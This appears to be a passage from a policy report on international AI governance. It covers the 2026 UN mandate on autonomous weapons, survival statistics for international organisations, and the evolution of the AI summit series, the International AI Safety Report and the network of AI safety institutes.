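Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the EU, and used the consensus rule to block formal sessions for much of the week, so delegates had to work informally. They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, having agreed to two years of work on "the elaboration of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether to make it a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). It will report to a meeting of the parties in 2028.

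The mandate is to "elaborate" an international instrument, not to "negotiate" one, because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed this afterwards. The difference may be small, since UN bodies often use "elaborate" for drafting treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted one in 2024. But the parties to the CCW also used the verb in 2021, and nobody drafted a treaty as a result. The main change since then is that the verb now applies to an international instrument rather than to "possible measures".

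The new instruction is nearly a negotiating mandate. Its weakness is that the parties must agree by consensus again in 2028, both on the text and on whether it is binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and recalled that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Both are right, since governments can keep working towards a treaty but its opponents have given up very little.

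Russia attracted most of the blame, but a Brazilian diplomat said that "some people are hiding behind Russia," according to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026). Two EU diplomats told reporters that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. According to the same report, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which had pushed for stronger terms, softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving without a result. Under consensus, the governments that most want a result lose the most if a conference fails, so they tend to give way.

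Twelve years of expert talks have helped by giving governments a text, which they did not have in 2014. The talks have done less to change the leading military powers' views on binding rules. They have also kept supporters of a treaty in a forum where any one opponent can block it. Human Rights Watch recommended an independent treaty process in 2021, like the ones that produced the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. In March 2026, in den Bosch warned Reuters that some countries might start one if the convention's parties could not agree. The new mandate gives those countries a reason to wait until 2028. A separate treaty would come sooner, but it would probably not include the states that build most of the weapons.

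### How long each case took

| Case | First study meeting | Negotiating mandate | Years to mandate | Treaty | Years from mandate to treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | May 2006 | December 2007 | 1.6 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | 8.0 |
| High seas | February 2006 | June 2015 | 9.3 | High seas treaty, June 2023 | 8.0 |
| Biological weapons | August 2003 | None | 23 so far | None | – |
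| Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | November 2026, with legal status left open | 12.5 | None; report due in 2028 | – |

The two eight-year figures match by coincidence, and they depend on which decision counts as the mandate. The Paris Agreement came directly from the Durban mandate of 2011, not from Bali's. Counted from Durban, the climate case took 5.6 years to reach a mandate and another 4.0 to reach a treaty. The General Assembly decided in 2015 to develop a high seas agreement, but it didn't convene a conference to negotiate the text until December 2017. Counted from that later decision, the figures are 11.9 and 5.5 years. By any of these counts, governments took more than nine years to get from a first study meeting to a treaty.

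### What went with a move to negotiation

| Condition | Climate | High seas | Biological weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date for a decision | End of the dialogue, December 2007 | September 2015, set in 2012 | Review conferences, about every five years | Review conferences, about every five years |
| Leading coalition | EU and many developing countries | EU and developing countries, from 2011 | Many states wanted verification, but with different priorities | Seven sponsors, with over 70 states behind one text |
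| Outside shock | Scientific assessment of 2007 | None obvious | Anthrax letters of 2001; Covid-19 | Wars in Ukraine and Gaza |
| New government in a reluctant state | Australia, 2007 | United States, 2009 | United States, 2009 and 2021, among others | United States, 2017, 2021 and 2025 |

Governments that moved to negotiation all did so at or shortly before a date when a decision was due, but the date alone did not cause the move. The parties to the biological weapons convention held review conferences in 2006, 2011 and 2016 without reopening negotiations, and the CCW's parties put off the question in 2016 and 2021. On the high seas, supporters' pressure produced the deadline, which they accepted in Rio because they could not get negotiations. A date seems to help an already strong coalition by giving it something to organise around and by making further delay visible.

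The coalitions that made progress on the high seas and autonomous weapons had a specific proposal. Support for negotiating on autonomous weapons grew quickly once there was a draft, and two groups with different aims could both back the high seas package. Supporters of verification for biological weapons were also numerous and had a text, the 2001 draft protocol. But the United States had studied that draft for years before rejecting it, and it was unlikely to learn anything new about inspections from further meetings.

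Outside shocks had less predictable effects, because a frightening event can persuade governments either that they need rules or that they need to be free of them. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001, and weeks later the American delegation tried to end the verification talks for good. Covid-19 may have made it easier to set up the working group in 2022. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave campaigners examples of the danger, but they also gave armies more reason to want autonomous weapons.

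A change of government in a reluctant state also mattered less than one might expect. George W. Bush was president both when the United States refused to negotiate on climate in Montreal and when it gave way in Bali. Barack Obama's administration declined to revive the verification protocol in 2009 and resisted the high seas negotiations in Rio before joining the consensus in 2015. The United States has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons under Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The clearest example of a new government making a difference is the Biden administration, which changed policy in its first year by calling for a working group on biological weapons, though this only led to more study.

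Governments also found it easier to agree on a mandate when they left the legal status of the result open. They did this on climate in Bali, where they promised an "agreed outcome", and on autonomous weapons in 2026. On the high seas, they insisted on deciding first that the agreement would be binding, which took until 2015. An open mandate comes sooner but postpones the argument over legal form, which climate negotiators were still having in Copenhagen and did not settle until Paris.

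### Why four cases are weak evidence

With only four cases, some condition is quite likely to fit the outcomes by chance. Two of these cases have led to treaties and two have not. A condition assigned to each case by coin toss would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes. With four such conditions, the chance that at least one matches is about 23%, and a long enough list would almost certainly contain a match.

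Deciding whether a condition was present also involves some judgement. Nearly every two-year period contains a war, an epidemic or an alarming scientific report, and it is tempting to call such an event a shock only if governments acted afterwards. The high seas are marked "none obvious" partly because there was no sudden change there to explain.

These cases are well known because they lasted for years, involved many governments and produced many documents. A study group that met twice and then stopped would be much harder to find, so the selection probably makes study bodies look more durable and productive than they usually are. Other well-documented cases could also change the conclusions. A UN expert group on plastic in the oceans met from 2018 to 2020, and governments opened treaty negotiations in 2022, but they failed to agree on a text in 2024 and again in 2025. Experts at the UN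 have discussed how states should behave in cyberspace since 2004. In 2025 governments made those talks permanent, still without a mandate to draft a treaty.

The cases are also not independent of each other. The same foreign ministries took part in all of them, often sending the same people. Meyer, who chairs the biological weapons group, also spoke for Brazil when it proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. A government that regretted a vague study mandate in one field will be more careful about the mandate's wording in the next.

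The most serious problem is that the two cases with treaties concern the environment and the two without concern weapons. That difference explains the outcomes at least as well as any of the four conditions. States that negotiate over weapons worry about what a rival could do if it cheated, and they often cannot check. They have less to fear from a country that cheats on a marine reserve, which mostly gains more fish. Frontier AI has commercial and scientific uses unrelated to war, but the United States and China both see it as a source of military power, so the weapons cases, which moved more slowly, may be the better guide.

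## Statistics on how long international bodies last

A few well-known cases can make study bodies look more durable than they are. Political scientists have reduced this problem by listing hundreds of international organisations, including obscure ones, and recording which have ended. Most of these lists cover only organisations with a treaty and a secretariat, so they are at best indirect evidence about the AI dialogues.

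### How formal organisations end

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites a count by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who found 561 international organisations founded since 1815. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. She counted only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She left out bodies created by existing organisations, such as the WTO's working groups and the UN's working group on the high seas.

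| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A new organisation replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It lapsed, with no activity for over ten years | 48 |
| It merged with another organisation or became part of one | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

It is not known how the few others ended. In 101 cases another organisation took over at least some of the work, so only about a fifth of the 561 organisations ended without a successor. Expiry was rare, but this is little reason to expect the UN Global Dialogue to last, because most founders of formal organisations set no end date.

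Even famous cases are hard to classify. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats the United Nations as the successor to the League of Nations. Debre and Dijkstra also separate death from replacement, but they list the League as dead.

The 218 defunct organisations lasted 23 years on average. This figure understates how long organisations last because it excludes those that still exist. Debre and Dijkstra accounted for surviving organisations and found a median lifespan of about 65 years in their smaller sample.

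Of the 561 organisations on Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list, 47 (about 8%) ended within their first decade. The list includes only organisations founded by 2005, so she could follow each one for at least ten years. The risk of ending remained fairly high for about thirty years after founding and levelled off at about fifty years.

International organisations have ended in waves. Of those in existence, 25% ended in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s. The share was 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of these endings. Debre and Dijkstra found that armed disputes between members and falling national incomes had no significant effect on whether organisations survived, but they accept that major upheavals have ended organisations with few staff. The AI dialogues also have few staff, so they would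 be vulnerable to such upheavals.

How long organisations last also varies by subject. Excluding replacements and mergers, technical and scientific organisations ended at about half the rate of economic ones, and security organisations at about 1.8 times that rate. This is mildly encouraging for the institute network, which does technical work, and less so for the US–China dialogue.

Organisations with many members lasted longer, but successful organisations also attract members, so size may be a result of survival. Global organisations appear to last longer than regional ones, but this depends heavily on what counts as an ending. With other features held equal, European organisations ended at about seven times the rate of global ones. If only complete endings count, the ratio drops to about 2.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

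An organisation's work can also outlast it. In 1902 the United States and eight West European countries set up a secretariat to standardise the names of drugs. It stopped work when the First World War cut its funds and made travel difficult. Governments resumed the effort between the wars, and the World Health Organization took it over after 1948.

### Does a secretariat keep an organisation alive?

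Debre and Dijkstra studied 150 formal organisations that existed between 1815 and 2014. They chose most of them at random within categories of subject and region, but made sure to include prominent ones such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 36 had ceased to exist, 16 had been replaced by successors, 9 had become part of other organisations and 89 were still running.

Secretariat size was the clearest predictor of an organisation's death. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff died at roughly a quarter of the rate of smaller ones in the whole-period model, and at about a ninth of the rate in the model that starts in 1945. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the second runs from about 2% to 59% of the smaller organisations' rate.

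Only four of the large organisations ceased to exist. Three, including the League and the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, ended because of major upheavals. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, was an early body for cooperation on computing and was weakened by rapid change in its field and competition from UNESCO. This is only one case, but an AI body could easily face the same two problems.

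Staff can help to save an organisation. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to give more and kept working. But powerful governments also tend to give large staffs to organisations they already value and would keep anyway. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and do not claim to have settled whether the staff or the governments' support explains why these organisations survive. This matters for proposals to give the AI summits a secretariat, because hiring 60 people would not make governments care more about the meetings.

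Reverse causation could also be more direct, if failing organisations lose staff before they close. This is a reasonable worry because Debre and Dijkstra used staff numbers from the last year available. However, when they checked older records, they found only two organisations whose staff had shrunk.

Missing records are a bigger concern, because exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if descriptions of it gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Some large but poorly documented organisations that failed may therefore have been counted as small, which would overstate the risk of having a small secretariat.

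International bodies with few staff can also last a long time. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, had a staff of 13.

Debre and Dijkstra found that exit clauses, amendment procedures and end dates in founding texts had no significant effect on whether an organisation survived, although rational design theory expects this flexibility to help organisations survive changing conditions. About three quarters of the organisations had such clauses, which leaves few without them for comparison. Organisations with vague mandates died less often than those with precise ones, but the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P ≈ .07). If the difference is real, the loose wording of the AI texts may help the dialogues last.

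By contrast, governments were less likely to replace organisations with strong powers, such as dispute settlement, and more likely to replace those whose members had diverged politically. A dialogue has no such powers, so its members lose little by starting another under a new name.

### Organisations that meet without getting anywhere

An organisation that holds an annual meeting counts as alive in these datasets even if it does nothing else. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure results as well. She used data from 1948 to 2013 on 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members, and assigned each organisation to one of three categories for each year.

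Gray classed an organisation as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a standard directory, left it out or listed it as inactive. This category includes dormant bodies. For each active organisation, she compared the trade among its members with the amount expected from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a common language or border. She classed an organisation as alive if its members traded at least as much as expected. She called the others zombies, because they kept meeting without making progress on their main goal.

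About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These shares describe the whole period, and an organisation could move between categories, so they don't mean that 38% of the organisations were always zombies.

Trade is a crude measure of an organisation's work. Countries may trade a lot because of some other agreement, or very little because of a civil war. The West African community ECOWAS achieved little on trade but became known for peacekeeping, which Gray's measure does not capture. Still, trade provides a baseline, which a similar study of the AI dialogues would lack.

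Gray attributes the differences mainly to the quality and independence of an organisation's staff, and her statistical tests support this. One of her examples is the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, which is based in Guyana. The country was fairly prosperous when governments chose it, but later became so poor and dangerous that good staff were hard to recruit. Gray's theory applies less well to a body with no staff, and she accepts that states can manage with little or no bureaucracy when they only need to coordinate. Running an incident channel may only require coordination, while comparing tests of frontier models probably requires specialists.

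Gray doubts that governments often create organisations they expect to fail, because they would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for one. A dialogue requires neither a building nor staff, so governments can start one with low expectations and have little reason to close it if it achieves little.

### When silence counts as the end

Treaties and secretariats leave records when they end, but an informal body may stop meeting without leaving any record that it has ended. Researchers then need a rule for how long a body must be inactive before they count it as ended. They also need one for formal organisations, since some of these gradually stop operating too, and the rules differ.

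| Study | Organisations | Period | When an inactive organisation counts as dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 formal | 1815–2015 | After more than ten years without activity |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 formal | 1815–2014 | After more than ten years without a full meeting, or once it has no secretariat or fewer than three members |
| Gray | 70 economic | 1948–2013 | In any year when the *Yearbook* omits it or lists it as inactive |

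The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation of North African states, shows how much survival statistics depend on the rule for deciding when an organisation is dead. It stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency. A summit in 2001 collapsed, and the members did not all meet again until 2012. A ten-year rule would have classed the organisation as dead by then, yet Gray found that a widely used dataset recorded it as existing throughout.

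A ten-year rule is very slow for AI. If the Geneva summit in June 2027 were the last, the series could not count as dead until the middle of 2037. A shorter rule could, for example, count a body as dormant after twice its longest previous gap between meetings. For the AI summits, that would be 32 months after Geneva, in early 2030. Any such rule will sometimes count a body as dead shortly before it meets again.

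### Informal bodies

*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) lists 149 informal intergovernmental bodies, starting with the Concert of Europe in 1815. Each has at least three member states and holds recurring high-level meetings, but has no treaty and no secretariat of its own. Security is the main subject of 32% of them, compared with 4% of formal organisations, so governments commonly discuss a sensitive subject in this way.

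Of the four AI dialogues, only the summit series clearly fits this definition. The US–China dialogue has too few members. The UN Global Dialogue belongs to an existing organisation, the UN, and uses its secretariat. The institute network is probably too technical, since Vabulas and Snidal exclude networks of lower-level officials who cannot make broad political commitments.

Vabulas and Snidal describe informal bodies as "remarkably durable", despite having far less structure than formal ones. Governments could easily abandon them or turn them into treaty organisations, but usually go a long time without doing either. This seems to contradict the finding that organisations with small secretariats end more often. Part of the explanation may be that bodies without staff cost almost nothing to continue.

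How bodies get onto the list probably explains some of it too. An informal body must meet repeatedly to qualify, so one that collapsed after a single meeting is unlikely to appear. The first G7 summit, at Rambouillet in 1975, was meant to be the only one, and it would not be remembered as an institution if no others had followed. Formal organisations can enter the records when governments found them, even if they fail soon afterwards. This biases comparisons in favour of informal bodies, especially in the early years, which are the ones that matter for the AI dialogues.

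Vabulas and Snidal warn that they were more likely to find bodies that are well established, large or visible online. Most informal bodies are fairly new, since their numbers only began to rise quickly in the 1980s. These newer bodies have not been through a period like the 1930s and 1940s, when formal organisations ended at the highest rates.

Which bodies count as informal is also open to dispute. Vabulas and Snidal found 235 bodies that nearly met their definition, and those they count as informal are typically smaller than formal organisations. *The new terrain of global governance* counts any organisation with a non-binding founding text as informal. On that definition, informal organisations make up a third of those in operation and are about as large as formal ones.

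### What to expect of a young dialogue

The data on formal organisations allow a rough estimate for a new body with few staff. If half of all organisations have small secretariats, and these end at between four and nine times the rate of the others, an overall risk of 8% in the first decade implies a risk of about 13% to 15% for the small ones. This estimate indicates only the scale of the risk, because the overall figure includes organisations that others replaced, while the ratios come from outright deaths. It suggests that even a small formal organisation will probably last ten years.

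A dialogue without a treaty could do worse, because nobody has promised to keep it going, or better, because it is so cheap.

 

Gray's results suggest that a dialogue is more likely to survive and achieve little than to die, since zombies outnumbered dead organisations by almost four to one. Debre (2022), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, similarly distinguishes death from decline, meaning a gradual loss of strength, numbers, quality or value. In a body without a budget or staff, a fall in the rank of attendees may be an early sign of decline. Gray notes that members of failing organisations send fewer and less important delegates, and an informal body depends on attendees who can commit their governments.

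The risk that an international organization will end also rises with the share of members that leave, according to Borzyskowski and Vabulas in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* They find, however, that the exit of a dominant regional power can also prompt reform or bring countries back. The UN Global Dialogue could continue after losing several governments, but the US–China dialogue would end if either government left.

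Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, Debre and Dijkstra, and Gray all built on versions of the same list of intergovernmental organizations, so their findings support each other less than findings from separate lists would. The list's third version, Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)* (2019), stops in 2014, nine years before the first AI summit.

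## The AI summit series and the institute network, 2023 to 2026

The statistics on international bodies end before the first AI summit, but the summits have now run long enough to be studied as a separate case. They have no charter, so each host government decides its meeting's purpose, whom to invite and what to ask the guests to sign. By early 2026, four governments had hosted a summit.

### The four summits compared

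| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's stated purpose | Identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI | Build on Bletchley, with equal weight on safety, innovation and inclusivity | Advance the public interest and narrow digital divides | Show what AI can do for people, planet and progress |
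| States attending | 28 and the EU | About 30 and the EU | Over 100 | Over 100 |
| States signing | 28 and the EU | Leaders: 10 and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | About 60 and the EU | Nearly 90, counting international organisations |
| Notable refusals | None | China | United States, United Kingdom | None among the leading AI states |
| Did China sign? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the United States sign? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

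The UK government set out its purpose as host in *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). About 150 people took part in the summit. Every government present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the list in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The totals for Bletchley and Seoul are similar, but some of the countries differ. The signatures in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) don't quite match Velasco and colleagues' statement that the same participants came to both summits. Brazil, China and Ireland signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed in Seoul but had not been at Bletchley. China did join the Seoul talks, as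 Landi reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (2024).

Sources differ on how many signed the Paris statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day, while Climate Action counted 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. A few governments probably signed late. The attendance figure comes from the opening of the statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces. It refers to participants from over 100 countries, not official delegations.

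China and the United States both signed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, but only the United States signed in Seoul and only China signed in Paris. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government still endorsed the declaration, which shows how little the text required of it.

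China has signed three of the four main declarations, including the one at Bletchley, but it has never belonged to the group that tests models together. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries and the EU met the leading AI companies separately and agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. The same eleven participants signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and most of them went on to found the institute network.

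### From safe development to wide benefits

The British government deliberately chose a narrow subject for the summit. In the *AI Safety Summit introduction*, officials argued that other forums were already dealing with AI's wider risks and that the summit should complement rather than duplicate their work. But according to the chair's summary, many participants at Bletchley asked governments to tackle present harms, such as bias and disinformation, at the same time as the dangers of frontier AI.

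From Seoul onward, the summits covered more than safety. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists one ministerial session on safety and another on sustainability and resilience, which covered energy use, jobs and disinformation. France then called its meeting the AI Action Summit and added work on employment, innovation and culture. In the Paris statement, governments commended the first two summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new ones on frontier AI. The priorities listed in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada were the public interest and digital divides. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused mostly on what AI could do for development.

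Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). One priority is prosperity and progress for all, and the other is "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The agenda therefore still includes safety, but the emphasis has shifted from how companies develop AI, as at Bletchley, to how people use it.

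Switzerland's plans for the summit have changed. In New Delhi in February 2026, President Guy Parmelin announced the summit and said it would focus on international law, especially commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The two priorities his government adopted six months later do not mention law. Swiss officials say they have kept the framework open enough to follow a fast-moving field, so the subject could change again before June.

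France had already moved away from the Bletchley format when Donald Trump took office, three weeks before the Paris summit. The leaders in Seoul referred to the "upcoming AI Action Summit" in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president and running for re-election, so the change of name, at least, had nothing to do with Trump. The new administration's hostility to AI regulation may have weakened the Paris text.

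When the subject changes with each host, governments can leave business unfinished without announcing it. Participants at Bletchley discussed policies that went much further than the declaration. Several suggested that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Other proposals were that governments presume a model dangerous until it is proved safe, and that they test models early in training instead of waiting until release. According to the chair's summary, participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France.

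In Seoul, ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. The task was well chosen, because in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment only groups that knew where the danger began avoided disaster. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains any thresholds.

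### Why hosts wanted breadth, and what critics said

Most governments have no frontier developer in their country, so they gain little from a meeting about the dangers of other countries' models and more from one about AI in health, farming or energy. Parmelin made a related argument in New Delhi when he urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. Velasco and colleagues also accept that a summit devoted to safety can look too negative and neglect AI's benefits.

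The summits' broader scope brought in more countries, and the number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. But the United States, China and Britain, the three countries that matter most to a discussion of frontier AI safety, had all signed at Bletchley. Most of the later signatories have no frontier developer to supervise. Their presence makes the series more representative, which has some value in itself, but adds little to governments' ability to manage the most capable models.

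Critics complained that the summits had lost their focus on frontier AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it found the text vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Both had wanted more on safety all along, but they were right that the focus had been lost. Velasco and colleagues point out that the G7, the OECD and the UN all discuss AI in general, but no forum other than the summits concentrates on the most capable systems.

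RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes political momentum fading at the main Paris summit while researchers at side events presented real progress on managing AI risks. The summit's results included an observatory on AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration for nearly opposite reasons. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government first cited concerns about national security and "global governance", which could mean that it wanted less global governance. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* gives a fuller explanation that suggests the reverse. The government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about security. US Vice President JD Vance warned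 delegates that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. A tougher, more detailed statement might have won over Britain, but it would have given the Americans further reason not to sign.

The US and UK declined to sign the Paris summit declaration in 2025, although France and India did secure China's signature (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). A year later, the US, UK and China all signed the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives. Governments evidently dislike signing even non-binding statements they disagree with, so these declarations faced the trade-off between breadth and depth that Downs and colleagues described, although non-binding texts were supposed to be mostly free of it.

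### A plan to keep the subject

Velasco and colleagues wrote their briefing shortly before the Paris meeting because they saw the series losing focus and wanted to stop that. One of the lead authors, Henry de Zoete, had inside knowledge from running the British preparations for Bletchley. Two co-authors worked for Google DeepMind and so had an interest in the briefing's recommendation that leading AI companies get a place at the main table.

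One proposal compared three possible subjects for the summits: the governance of advanced AI alone, both its governance and its opportunities, or a wide range of AI issues, as in Paris. According to the proposal, the third would draw in a much larger group of technology companies and entangle the talks in old disputes, such as how to regulate social media. It recommended splitting the summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group would deal with advanced AI and negotiate any political declaration. In Track 2, the host could invite whom it liked and discuss how AI might serve the public.

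To join the core group, a government would have to meet criteria such as national AI capability, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent or experience with regulation. The suggested members are fifteen countries and the EU, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States and its allies. None of the countries is in Africa or Latin America, though Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended the Bletchley summit. Those five governments would move from the only group to a secondary one, and it is hard to see why they would agree.

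The rest of the plan covers how to run the series.

| Question | Options considered | Recommendation | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; turns by region; joint hosts | Bids from the region whose turn it is, with a decision two years ahead | Governments volunteer, without a vote |
| Who keeps the records and organises? | The host with a small working group; a small lasting team beside the host's staff; an independent secretariat | A small lasting team | The host's own ministries |
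| Who attends? | The host's choice; fixed criteria; a core group plus guests; every country | The two tracks | The host's choice |
| Who sets the agenda? | The host; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts together; a steering committee | Three successive hosts, working from a roadmap for several years | The host, with some help from the hosts before and after |
| How often? | Yearly, with continuous work between; about every six months; yearly, with interim meetings | Yearly, with interim meetings of the core group | Gaps of roughly 6, 9, 12 and 16 months |

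### Which proposals governments took up

Hosts now plan further ahead. The Swiss government declared its interest in June 2025, two years before the Geneva summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the government had completed its preparations in close collaboration with India and secured the money. It confirmed the plan in New Delhi the following month. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* names the Emirates as a partner for Geneva and as host for 2028, but gives no date for the 2028 summit. This is close to the "troika" proposed in the briefing, in which the previous, current and next hosts help each other. The briefing called for governments to choose the next three hosts within six months, and they took about a year.

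Two other recommendations came about without anyone adopting them. The briefing favours neutral venues because the major AI powers are more likely to come, and Geneva is one such venue. The hosts have also rotated by region, though only between Europe and Asia, in the order Britain, South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the Emirates.

Closer ties with the UN have also been proposed. The Geneva summit will take place alongside AI for Good, an annual event run by the UN's telecommunications agency, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Sharing a venue and a week makes it easier for delegates to attend both, but does not settle which forum handles which issues.

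Governments have not created a core group, a vote on hosts or a lasting team. The briefing proposed closed technical meetings of the core group, but the Swiss preparatory events will be open to companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. The annual schedule has also slipped. If governments keep to the Geneva date, each interval between summits will have been longer than the last, while the models under discussion change faster than in 2023.

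Governments took up the ideas that make a summit easier to organise and passed over those that would each have taken some control away from the host. The briefing suggests that the loose format helped secure high-level commitment, because each host could shape the meeting around its own priorities, and warns that too many rules could put hosts off. If this is right, the freedom that lets the subject drift also makes governments willing to host, and a stricter series might have run out of hosts.

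Hosting is also fairly cheap. The main event in Geneva will cost around CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government expects sponsors to contribute and promises that their money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. The event will bring together presidents, prime ministers and company heads for two days, and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations. With costs this low and attendance at this level, the summits can probably continue whether or not they achieve much on frontier AI.

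### The International AI Safety Report

Two products of the early summits did not depend on the next host's interests. One is the "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which the participating countries agreed at Bletchley to support. The British technology ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. A group of academics would write the text, with advice from a panel of representatives from the participating countries. The mandate was purely educative: to build a shared, science-based understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. The writers do not recommend policies.

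| Edition | Published | Contributors and backing |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024, before Seoul | 75 experts; 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025, before Paris | About 100 experts; 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Two short updates | October and November 2025 | Bengio's team |
| Second full report | February 2026, before New Delhi | Over 100 experts; about 30 countries and organisations, without the United States |

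Each of the three main editions came out shortly before a summit. The summits gave the writers a deadline and an audience, even after the hosts had turned to other subjects. In Seoul, ministers welcomed the interim version and said they looked forward to the final one before the Paris summit, and Bengio's team published it in time.

The updates were a response to how fast AI was advancing. The first full report was finished in early December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model that were far better than earlier ones on several difficult tests of reasoning and programming, and Bengio had to add a note about them at the front. By the autumn of 2025 his team had concluded that a yearly report was too slow, and it published two short updates. Velasco and colleagues had proposed something similar, an interim "State of the Science" report for the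 core group to discuss, but no core group existed to discuss the updates.

The way the report handles disagreement has helped it survive. Governments can comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to print, and where experts disagree they describe the range of opinion. This resembles the report that two facilitators wrote on the climate dialogue of 2005 to 2007. At the UN climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The American government supported the first full edition of the AI report but not the second, which came out anyway. Under line-by-line approval, an American objection could have delayed it for months.

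But governments can also ignore a report that they do not have to approve. Ministers at Bletchley wanted a common factual basis for their policies. The countries that signed the Paris and New Delhi declarations had one in the report, but neither declaration makes much use of it.

### The institutes and their network

The other lasting product is the network of government institutes. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test new models and research safety, and the United States announced its own the same week. In Seoul the leaders of ten countries and the EU stated their "shared ambition to develop an international network". They listed possible joint work, including sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests, but qualified most of it with "may" or "where appropriate".

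Officials from the institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU, which the European AI Office represents. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, take part only through the EU. Kenya is the only member that was not in the Seoul group.

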